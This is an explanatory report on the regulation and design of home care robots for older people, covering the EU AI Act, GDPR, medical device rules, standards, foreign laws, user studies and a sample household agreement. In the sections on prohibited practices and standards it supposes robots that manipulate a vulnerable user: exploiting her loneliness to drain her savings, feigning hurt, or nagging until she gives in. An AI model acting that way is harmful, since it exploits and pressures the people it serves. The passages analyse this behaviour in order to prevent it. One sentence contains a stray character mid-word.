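Under the amendment, the Act's requirements for high-risk products also no longer apply directly to machinery, which matters for a robot with wheels and an arm. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes that regulation as now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission's May draft predates the change, so its passages about machinery are out of date.

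This should make no difference to the mood detector, which is high-risk because of what it infers, not because of the machine it is part of. One robot could therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules for its arm and the AI Act's rules for its mood detector.

### What applies already

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, which has been illegal since February 2025. Article 5 bans AI that exploits someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of materially distorting their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

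Because the ban doesn't require intent, it could cover a robot that learned a manipulative tactic nobody programmed. If the robot learned that Greta agrees to almost anything when she is lonely, and used this to sell services to her until her savings ran out, that would probably be illegal. If it looked hurt until she took a prescribed pill, that probably wouldn't be illegal, because the pill is unlikely to do her significant harm. Most paternalism resembles the pill example, so the ban protects older people much better from exploitation than from pressure for their own good.

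A different ban could apply to the people who look after Greta. Employers may not use emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and her flat is also her carer's workplace. A home care company that used the robot to monitor its carer's mood would very likely break the law. The law is less clear if the robot analyses every voice in the room but the company receives only the results for Greta. The manufacturer could avoid the problem by having the robot analyse only Greta's voice.

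Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation professionally has also had to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission has published final guidance on this duty in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). According to *AI Transparency*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the notice can be written, spoken or an icon, but must be clear and come no later than the first exposure. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, points out that giving notice does not by itself make the use lawful.

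A single notice before the first exposure does little for someone who has forgotten it by lunchtime. A larger gap is that the duty to give notice falls only on organisations and people acting professionally. A care company that supplies Greta's robot must tell her that the robot reads her mood, but Hanna has no such duty if she buys Greta the same robot as a present. The manufacturer must still make sure Greta knows she is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but that does not tell her what the robot infers about her.

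Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed them from August 2026, largely because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on Greta's robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on exploiting vulnerability and on most emotion recognition at work | Limits on manipulation and on monitoring carers |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | A care company must tell Greta |
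| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the uses in Annex III | Covers the mood detector and disease flags |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery | Covers the arm's safety software and any medical functions |

A robot model is exempt from the new requirements if the manufacturer有 lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date and the design does not change significantly afterwards. A mood-reading robot that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale, unchanged, in 2032. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A robot that gets new software every few months may lose the exemption, depending on which updates count as a significant change of design.

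The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains why even manufacturers who want to comply lack clear standards to follow. Those who follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management.

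Some organisations, including public bodies and private companies that provide public services, will also have to assess how a high-risk system from Annex III could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. This could apply to many care homes, but it does not apply to families. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

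### Health data in a private home

The AI Act does not change data protection law, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies alongside it. The GDPR gives special protection to health data, which includes more than medical records. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. A company that uses a log of toilet visits to look for urinary infections is clearly processing health data, even though the log lists only times and doors.

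A company may process health data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies. The best known is explicit consent, which must be specific and informed, and which Greta must be able to withdraw as easily as she gave it. Other exceptions are narrower:

- A care provider can use data it needs for health or social care if the people handling them have a duty of professional secrecy.
- Anyone can use data to protect a person's vital interests, but only when she is physically or legally unable to consent, for instance because she is unconscious on the floor.

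A home care nurse might therefore use the robot's records without asking Greta for separate consent under the GDPR. The manufacturer could not rely on the care exception to train its next model on the same records, and would probably need her explicit consent. The GDPR has no rule on who may consent for an adult who can't, so this depends on national law.

The company must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. European regulators look for warning signs such as sensitive data, vulnerable people, systematic monitoring and new technology, and normally expect an assessment when two are present. All four apply to Greta's robot. An honest assessment could catch many problems early, such as nightly reports that nobody needs. But companies do not have to publish it, so Greta and Hanna may never see the results.

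The GDPR exempts what people do with data in a purely personal or household activity. Hanna can read her mother's bathroom log on her phone, show it to her brother and keep it for years without breaking the GDPR, although other privacy laws may still limit her. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street, so it may not cover a robot that regularly records the shared stairwell either. Nor does it protect the companies that make the robot or store its data.

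This exemption makes sense for address books and holiday photographs. But relatives are often the first to see what a robot learns, and older people may fear that more than a company in another country seeing it. The GDPR gives Greta the right to see, correct and delete the data the manufacturer holds about her, but it gives her none of these rights against her daughter.

### When a reminder becomes a medical device

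Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease, or compensating for an injury or disability. Software for general wellbeing is not a medical device. The intended purpose is the one the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising, so two robots with identical software can have different legal status.

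A spoken reminder such as "it's eight o'clock, time for your pills" works like an alarm clock and is very unlikely to make the robot a medical device. If the robot measures Greta's blood pressure and advises her to skip a tablet, it almost certainly is one, because it is guiding her treatment. A reminder advertised by its manufacturer as improving adherence in patients with heart failure falls between these cases. Its software may be no more sophisticated than an alarm clock's, but the advertisement gives it something close to a medical purpose.

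Fall alerts are similar. A device that calls Hanna when Greta is on the floor can count as a safety alarm, like a pendant with a button. If the robot analyses Greta's gait to predict falls caused by a neurological disease, it is monitoring or predicting disease. An alarm sold specifically to compensate for a disability could be argued either way.

Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls at least into class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, so an independent body must assess it. From August 2028, this assessment also makes the AI inside a device high-risk under the AI Act, because medical devices, unlike machinery, remain fully covered by that law. Manufacturers therefore have a strong incentive to describe their robots as wellness companions. ElliQ's maker, for example, does not intend it to detect or treat medical conditions. Such a description may be accurate,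 but it also means that buyers get no independent check of whether the reminders help anyone.

### What the standards cover

A robot that counts as harmless under the law can still injure someone, for instance by running over their foot. The main standard for preventing such injuries is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. In June 2026 a second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval. It covers service robots in homes and businesses, including the conditions under which a robot may touch a person. It also adds material on functional safety, which concerns whether protective functions such as an emergency stop work when needed.

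The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 63310, *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025), covers how well robots for active assisted living (AAL) perform. It applies to robots that help with monitoring, communication, activities or mobility, among other things, and expressly excludes safety requirements.

Together the two standards cover whether the robot can hurt Greta and whether it performs its functions. Neither standard's published scope includes whether the robot accepts a refusal, who receives its alerts, whether Greta understands what it infers about her, or whether she forgets how to manage her pills after a year of reminders. A robot could meet both standards and still ask her about her tablets every ten minutes until she gave in. These things are harder to test than the force of a collision, but a laboratory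 could, for example, have a volunteer refuse the same reminder five times and record what the robot did next.

Neither standard is meant for medical robots, so if the manufacturer adds the function that adjusts Greta's tablets, it will have to find other standards for that function.

### Rules outside the AI Act

If Greta lived in Leeds, the duties in the AI Act would not protect her. In 2025 the Institution of Mechanical Engineers published *Automating the Home*, a report on robots that help people at home. Loughborough University, where one of the report's leaders works, said in a press release, *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*, that the UK has no clear framework for these robots. The strict safety standards for industrial and hospital robots don't suit homes with children, pets and untrained users.

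The report makes nine recommendations, including:

- safety standards for homes, modelled on ISO 13482 and enforced by law
- national ethical guidelines on consent and on when a person must oversee the robot
- a system for handling users' complaints
- national monitoring of how the robots perform over time
- a dedicated regulator for service and assistive robots

British data protection, product safety and medical device rules all apply to care robots, and the Mental Capacity Act applies to decisions made for someone who can't make them. But there is "no clear framework" in the sense that no one is responsible for the robot as a whole. A daughter worried that a robot was pressuring her parent would have to work out whether her complaint was about data, a faulty product or poor care, and it might be none of these. A dedicated regulator would help with that, but enforcing ISO 13482 would not,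 because a robot can be physically safe and still put pressure on people.

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects care services in England, neither requires nor forbids surveillance in them. Under its guidance, providers should be clear about why they want surveillance, consider less intrusive options, consult the people affected and respect their privacy. These steps are sensible for robots too. But the guidance is for registered care providers, so it does not apply to a family that installs a camera or robot in a parent's own house.

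Several American states have more detailed rules about cameras in care homes. In 2001, Texas passed one of the first laws letting residents have a camera in their room. These laws typically require the consent of any room-mate and a notice that recording is taking place.

The Illinois law, in force since 2016, is especially relevant to people with dementia. If a doctor finds that a resident can't understand the monitoring, a relative or other representative may consent for her, but only if she has not objected. She can object in words or visibly, and doesn't have to show that she has capacity. A resident who kept hanging a towel over the camera would have a good argument that she had objected. Residents can also set conditions, such as switching the camera off while they dress, wash or see an intimate partner.

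However, these laws are poorly suited to robots. The Illinois law covers audio recorders and cameras in a fixed position, but a robot's camera follows people around. The law also regulates recording, so it has little bearing on a radar sensor used to infer that someone is ill without storing pictures.

Japan uses public money to encourage care homes to monitor residents with sensors. Since 2021, its long-term care insurance has let some nursing homes run with fewer night staff if they install monitoring sensors for every resident, equip staff with devices such as headsets and take steps to keep residents safe. The policy openly addresses a shortage of carers that other countries also have, and its conditions offer some protection against homes that simply cut staff. But because the lower staffing level requires a sensor for every resident, one resident's refusal can affect the whole home's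 rota, which gives managers a financial reason to talk that resident out of refusing.

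## How can such a robot be set up so that its user stays in control?

Experiments suggest that people feel in control of a robot when they decide how it behaves, even if it then works by itself. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) described four versions of the Stretch robot to 21 people and asked how much control they would feel over each. The first version decides for itself when some tasks need doing. The second learns tasks from its user's demonstrations. A professional operator steers the third remotely, and the user steers the fourth.

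On a scale from 1 to 5, Yang and colleagues' statistical model predicts a rating of 3.4 for the robot the user steers, 2.5 for the one the user has taught and 1.5 for the one that decides for itself. It predicts 1.4 for the operator's robot, or 2.6 if the user trusts the operator. They conclude that involving a manufacturer or operator reduces the feeling of control more than the robot's independence does. But only the first robot's description mentioned starting tasks unasked, and only the second's mentioned a way to take over, so the gap between those two may have other causes.

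Preferences also varied with the task. Participants mostly chose robots that work by themselves for watering plants or fetching the post. But for fetching prescribed medicine after surgery, or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they ranked the robot they would steer highest and the one that decides for itself lowest. All participants were aged 18 to 34, and the researchers did not set out to recruit disabled people. Someone who has just had surgery, or who has dementia, may be unable to steer a robot to the medicine cupboard.

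In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) showed online videos to a general sample of 200 adults aged 21 to 76. In the videos, a robot that has analysed a person's activity tracker and calendar joins that person's session with a human coach. The robot tells the coach about some exercise and a "date night", which it interprets as intimate activity. In two of the four versions, it first asks the person what it may share.

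| Asks before sharing | Explains what it has inferred | Speaks up unasked | Privacy rating (out of 7) | Trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| No | Yes | No | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Yes | No | No | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Asking first raised the privacy rating by 1.6 points on average. Explanations and initiative seemed to matter much less, although the researchers tested only four of the eight possible combinations and could not fully separate their effects. The person in the videos approved everything, so the experiment shows that people like to see a robot ask, but not how they react when someone refuses.

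In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm fed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57. In one mode, participants chose how the fork picked up each piece, how it approached their mouth and when. In each of three other modes, the robot made one of these choices itself, sometimes with a deliberate error. Ratings did not differ significantly between modes, either in this group or among eight people with impairments who watched videos. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real preference.

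A robot that asks more questions does not necessarily give its user more control over a meal, since few people care about details such as the angle of the fork. One participant with quadriplegia disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command and have the robot "decide everything else", but still wanted to control the speed.

A later feeding robot, described by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, lets users choose whether it waits for a go-ahead at each stage or continues by itself. A man with quadriplegia who had helped to develop the system ate ten meals with it at home over five days. When poor light made its face detection unreliable, he steered the fork himself, and he found a starting position from which one button press brought it to his mouth. This is good evidence that manual control can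 let a user keep eating when the automation fails, but it comes from one expert user with researchers in the house.

### What may start without asking

A household can let the robot start no tasks by itself, only those on an agreed list, or any that nobody has forbidden. A robot that starts nothing is the easiest to control, but it can't help someone who forgets to ask. A list of forbidden tasks allows the most help, but the user has to foresee everything she might mind. An agreed list is usually the best default, although the robot will sometimes do nothing when the user would have welcomed help.

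Even for low-risk tasks, the list should include how the robot arrives as well as what it does. Opening the bedroom curtains is low-risk, but a robot that comes in to do it may find its user undressed. In *Situated Participatory Design*, Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2023) worked with nine residents of a senior living facility, aged 77 to 94, who designed tasks for a Stretch robot that the researchers steered. One resident wanted it to knock and wait, another wanted it to knock and come in, and a third was happy for it to enter whenever the door was open. One wanted ice at exactly four o'clock, while another wanted to summon the robot with a button.

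Andriella and colleagues recommend that a robot get human approval before it starts anything that could reduce its user's independence, such as giving unnecessary reminders. This may not keep the user in control if someone else gives the approval, such as a son who approves reminders for his mother.

### How the robot asks, and what silence means

When they were alone with the robot, almost all of Nilgar and colleagues' participants wanted it to ask for permission before the session, and half of them also wanted it to ask again during the session. Asking beforehand avoids interruptions, but people may change their minds or forget what they agreed to. Asking again protects them, as long as the robot does it rarely enough that they still listen. Participants preferred to answer by speaking, followed by gestures such as a nod. Gestures could help when the software can't understand someone's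 speech.

If nobody answers its question, the robot can treat the silence as a yes, a no or a sign of trouble. Treating it as a yes lets the task continue, and the feeding robot's option to continue by itself works this way. The man who tested it did not want this in bad light because he worried about the fork "nearing my eyes". Treating silence as a no is safer for most things, but it fails people who didn't hear the question or need longer to answer. Treating it as a sign of trouble makes sense after a possible fall, but would not work for ordinary reminders, as the Remindful trial showed. The household therefore needs a rule for each task. For example, if nobody answers, the robot might switch on the hall light, leave the pills in their box, or make a phone call after a suspected fall.

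In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked residents, staff and relatives at a nursing home about a robot that would fetch people for therapy. The groups agreed that the resident's decision should prevail, and a relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". But every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate people before accepting a refusal. If staff alone decide how many times the robot tries, they will probably have it try more often than the residents would.

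### How to pause it, and whether anyone is told

The user needs to be able to stop the robot's movements and turn off its sensors separately. A button within reach is the obvious control, but people who can't press one need an alternative. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes one feeding robot that users control with gestures they create themselves, and another that 11 older adults controlled by voice. The user should also be able to see that the sensors are off. Andriella and colleagues warn that a robot can seem more private than it is, for instance if its screen goes dark while the microphone keeps running. A shutter over the camera is a clearer signal than a dark screen.

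If the robot tells a relative about every pause, an alarm is less likely to stay off unnoticed, but the user then has to explain her pauses and may stop using them. If nobody is told, she has real privacy but may forget to end the pause. A private pause that ends by itself after an hour or two, with a spoken announcement, mostly avoids both problems. No alarm will go out if she falls during the pause, though, and she should know this when she chooses this setting.

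Carers may disagree about whether to let the user pause filming at all. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that filmed an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff were inclined to respect a request to stop filming, while caregivers thought they needed to observe the person to do their job. A household should settle this before the robot starts filming in the bathroom.

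### What is stored, and for how long

A robot must store some data to learn a routine. Storing everything can help explain an accident, but it may also leave the robot with an outdated picture of the person. Andriella and colleagues recommend making robots forget selectively, and deleting or securely retiring the data and the learned profile when the service ends.

One way to forget is to give older days less weight. Suppose a day's weight halves every 30 days. A month after a man comes home from hospital with a new routine, his days at home make up half the weight in his profile, and after three months they make up seven eighths. If the system instead weighted all days equally and had 300 days of data from before his illness, his first month at home would count for only 9%. The drawback of giving older days less weight is that the system also forgets things he does only occasionally, such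 as visiting his sister every other month.

### Who is alerted, and when

In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, ten of the 14 dementia carers and practitioners interviewed stressed that the robot should involve a carer in some situations, such as when there is a safety risk or the robot is unsure. Interviewees wanted this to depend on the time of day and how severe the confusion was, and did not want a message about every confused moment. One family carer preferred a phone call because it suggests urgency. A mental health practitioner thought it would be better for everyone if the robot could get someone back to bed without waking the carer. Interviewees also said they sometimes leave confusion uncorrected because correction upsets people, which is a good reason to base alerts on danger instead of confusion. The researchers interviewed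 nobody with dementia, so these are the views of the people who would receive the alerts.

The first person on the contact list should be someone who can come quickly, because a son who lives two hours away can do little to help at three in the morning.

An early alert gets help sooner but is more often false. Suppose a woman goes to the bathroom twice a night, and one visit in 50 lasts more than 20 minutes for a harmless reason. An alert at 20 minutes would then give about one false alarm every 25 nights. If only one visit in 500 lasts more than 40 minutes, waiting that long reduces false alarms to one every 250 nights, but she would lie on the floor 20 minutes longer after a fall. The robot could instead ask at 20 minutes whether she is all right and give her two minutes to answer. If it understands her nine times in ten, this also reduces false alarms to one every 250 nights, with only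 two minutes of extra delay. If it understands her half the time, she would get a false alarm every 50 nights.

Letting the user cancel an alert by saying she is fine gives her control and spares the carer false alarms. It fails when someone on the floor says she is fine out of embarrassment or confusion. The robot can accept her answer and ask again ten minutes later, which is less intrusive than ignoring her answer and alerting the carer.

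### How settings change with the user's health

People often don't know what they want from a robot until they have lived with it. In Stegner and colleagues' study, one resident asked for a newspaper delivery and realised after the first trial that another task would suit them better. Another at first wanted a simple interaction but later wanted more updates and deeper conversation. A third withdrew because the robot's presence distressed them. The first review should therefore come within days or weeks.

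After that, a household can review the setup on fixed dates or after events such as a hospital stay, or it can let the software adjust itself. Fixed dates are easy to remember but can come months after a stroke, while reviews after events are timely but miss slow decline. Software adjusts continuously, but someone still has to ask what the user has stopped doing for herself. Andriella and colleagues point out that the software may record a loss of autonomy as success, because the robot completes the tasks and the user makes little effort.

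Reviews can also go wrong if they only add functions and never remove any. The family installs another sensor after each scare, and nobody removes the old ones when they are no longer needed, such as after a hip injury has healed. Giving every new function an end date would prevent this, but someone would need to warn the user before a fall alarm lapses.

### Which of these measures have evidence

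Researchers have tested only a few of these measures, and mostly by asking people for their reactions.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Asking before sharing data | Tested in videos: 200 adults rated it better for privacy and trust |
| Letting the user teach the robot its tasks | Survey only: 21 young adults expected to feel more in control |
| Pausing, taking over, choosing when it continues by itself | Used successfully by one man over ten meals, with no comparison |
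| Trying the robot before settling on its behaviour | Observed: some older residents changed their minds after using it |
| Accepting a refusal, knocking, involving carers when there is danger | Requested in interviews, but not tested there |
| Rules for silence, private pauses, alert delays, deletion dates, regular reviews | Recommendation or argument only |

No study in the table shows that any of these measures keeps a person with dementia in control of a robot at home.

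### An agreement for one household

Maud, an invented woman of 79, has early dementia and lives alone. In November she went out at two in the morning in her slippers, thinking she was late for work. Her son Peter lives 40 minutes away. A care agency sends Dee every morning at ten and has a night worker on call nearby. Maud is able to decide about the robot, and her doctor says that missing her tablets for a day is not dangerous. The four of them write one page:

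| | Going out at night | Missed pills | Bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Front-door contact and hall motion sensor, 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Contact on the pillbox lid | Radar that detects only whether someone is there |
| What the robot says | When the door opens: "It's night-time, Maud. Are you going out?" | One reminder at 8.30, if the box is still shut | After 20 minutes: "Are you all right in there?" |
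| If she answers | It leaves her alone | If she says no, it drops the subject until tomorrow | If she says yes, it asks again ten minutes later |
| If she doesn't answer | If the hall sensor detects nobody for three minutes, it alerts the night worker, who rings Maud and then comes | Dee looks at the box at ten and asks her about it | After two minutes it alerts the night worker, who rings Maud and then comes |
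| When Peter hears | If Maud is missing or hurt | If Maud tells him | If Maud is hurt |
| What it keeps | Door openings, for seven days | Days when the box stayed shut, for 14 days | Alerts, for seven days |

The page also says:

- A red button by the bed turns off every sensor for two hours, and nobody hears about it. At night the front-door contact stays on, because Maud asked for this. She can change her mind by telling Dee.
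- Peter can't see the records unless Maud shows him.
- New functions stay off until Maud has tried them and agreed.
- If Maud keeps covering or unplugging a sensor, Dee removes it until they have all talked about it.
- They review the page after two weeks, then every three months, and after any hospital stay or change of medicine. Each review starts with what to remove.

Using the door as the trigger does the most to limit alerts. If Peter's phone rang whenever Maud got out of bed, two bathroom trips a night would wake him about 60 times a month. The pill rule depends on the medicine. If missing a tablet would be unsafe, Maud might agree that the robot should tell Dee about a missed dose the same morning.

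### A night when the robot is wrong

At 2.40 one morning, Maud remembers that the bin lorry comes early, so she takes a bag outside. The robot asks whether she is going out. She answers over her shoulder, but the software doesn't recognise the words. She comes back within a minute, but the hall sensor misses her. Three minutes later the robot alerts the night worker, who phones. Maud explains, rather crossly, about the bins. The mistake leads to one phone call and doesn't wake Peter.

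If she had taken out her hearing aids and missed the call, the worker would have let herself in at three in the morning and probably frightened her. At the next review they could add that the worker should ring the bell and call out her own name before entering.

The robot can also fail to step in when it should, which reveals a worse flaw. In March, Maud opens the door at the same hour, dressed for the office. The robot asks whether she is going out, and she says clearly that she is off to work. Because she has answered, the software follows the instructions on the page and leaves her alone, although this is the very situation that worried everyone in November.

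The page should therefore allow Maud ten minutes outside once she answers. If the hall sensor hasn't detected her by then, the robot alerts the night worker. She can still take out the bins without explaining herself to anyone, though she will get an unnecessary call if she stays out to look at the stars. On the night she sets off for work, she could be out in the cold for ten minutes before anyone knows. She and Peter have to decide whether they can accept that.

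None of this works if the battery in the door contact is flat, because the software can't distinguish a dead sensor from a door that stays shut all night. Once a week, Dee should set the robot to night mode, open the front door and check that the robot speaks.
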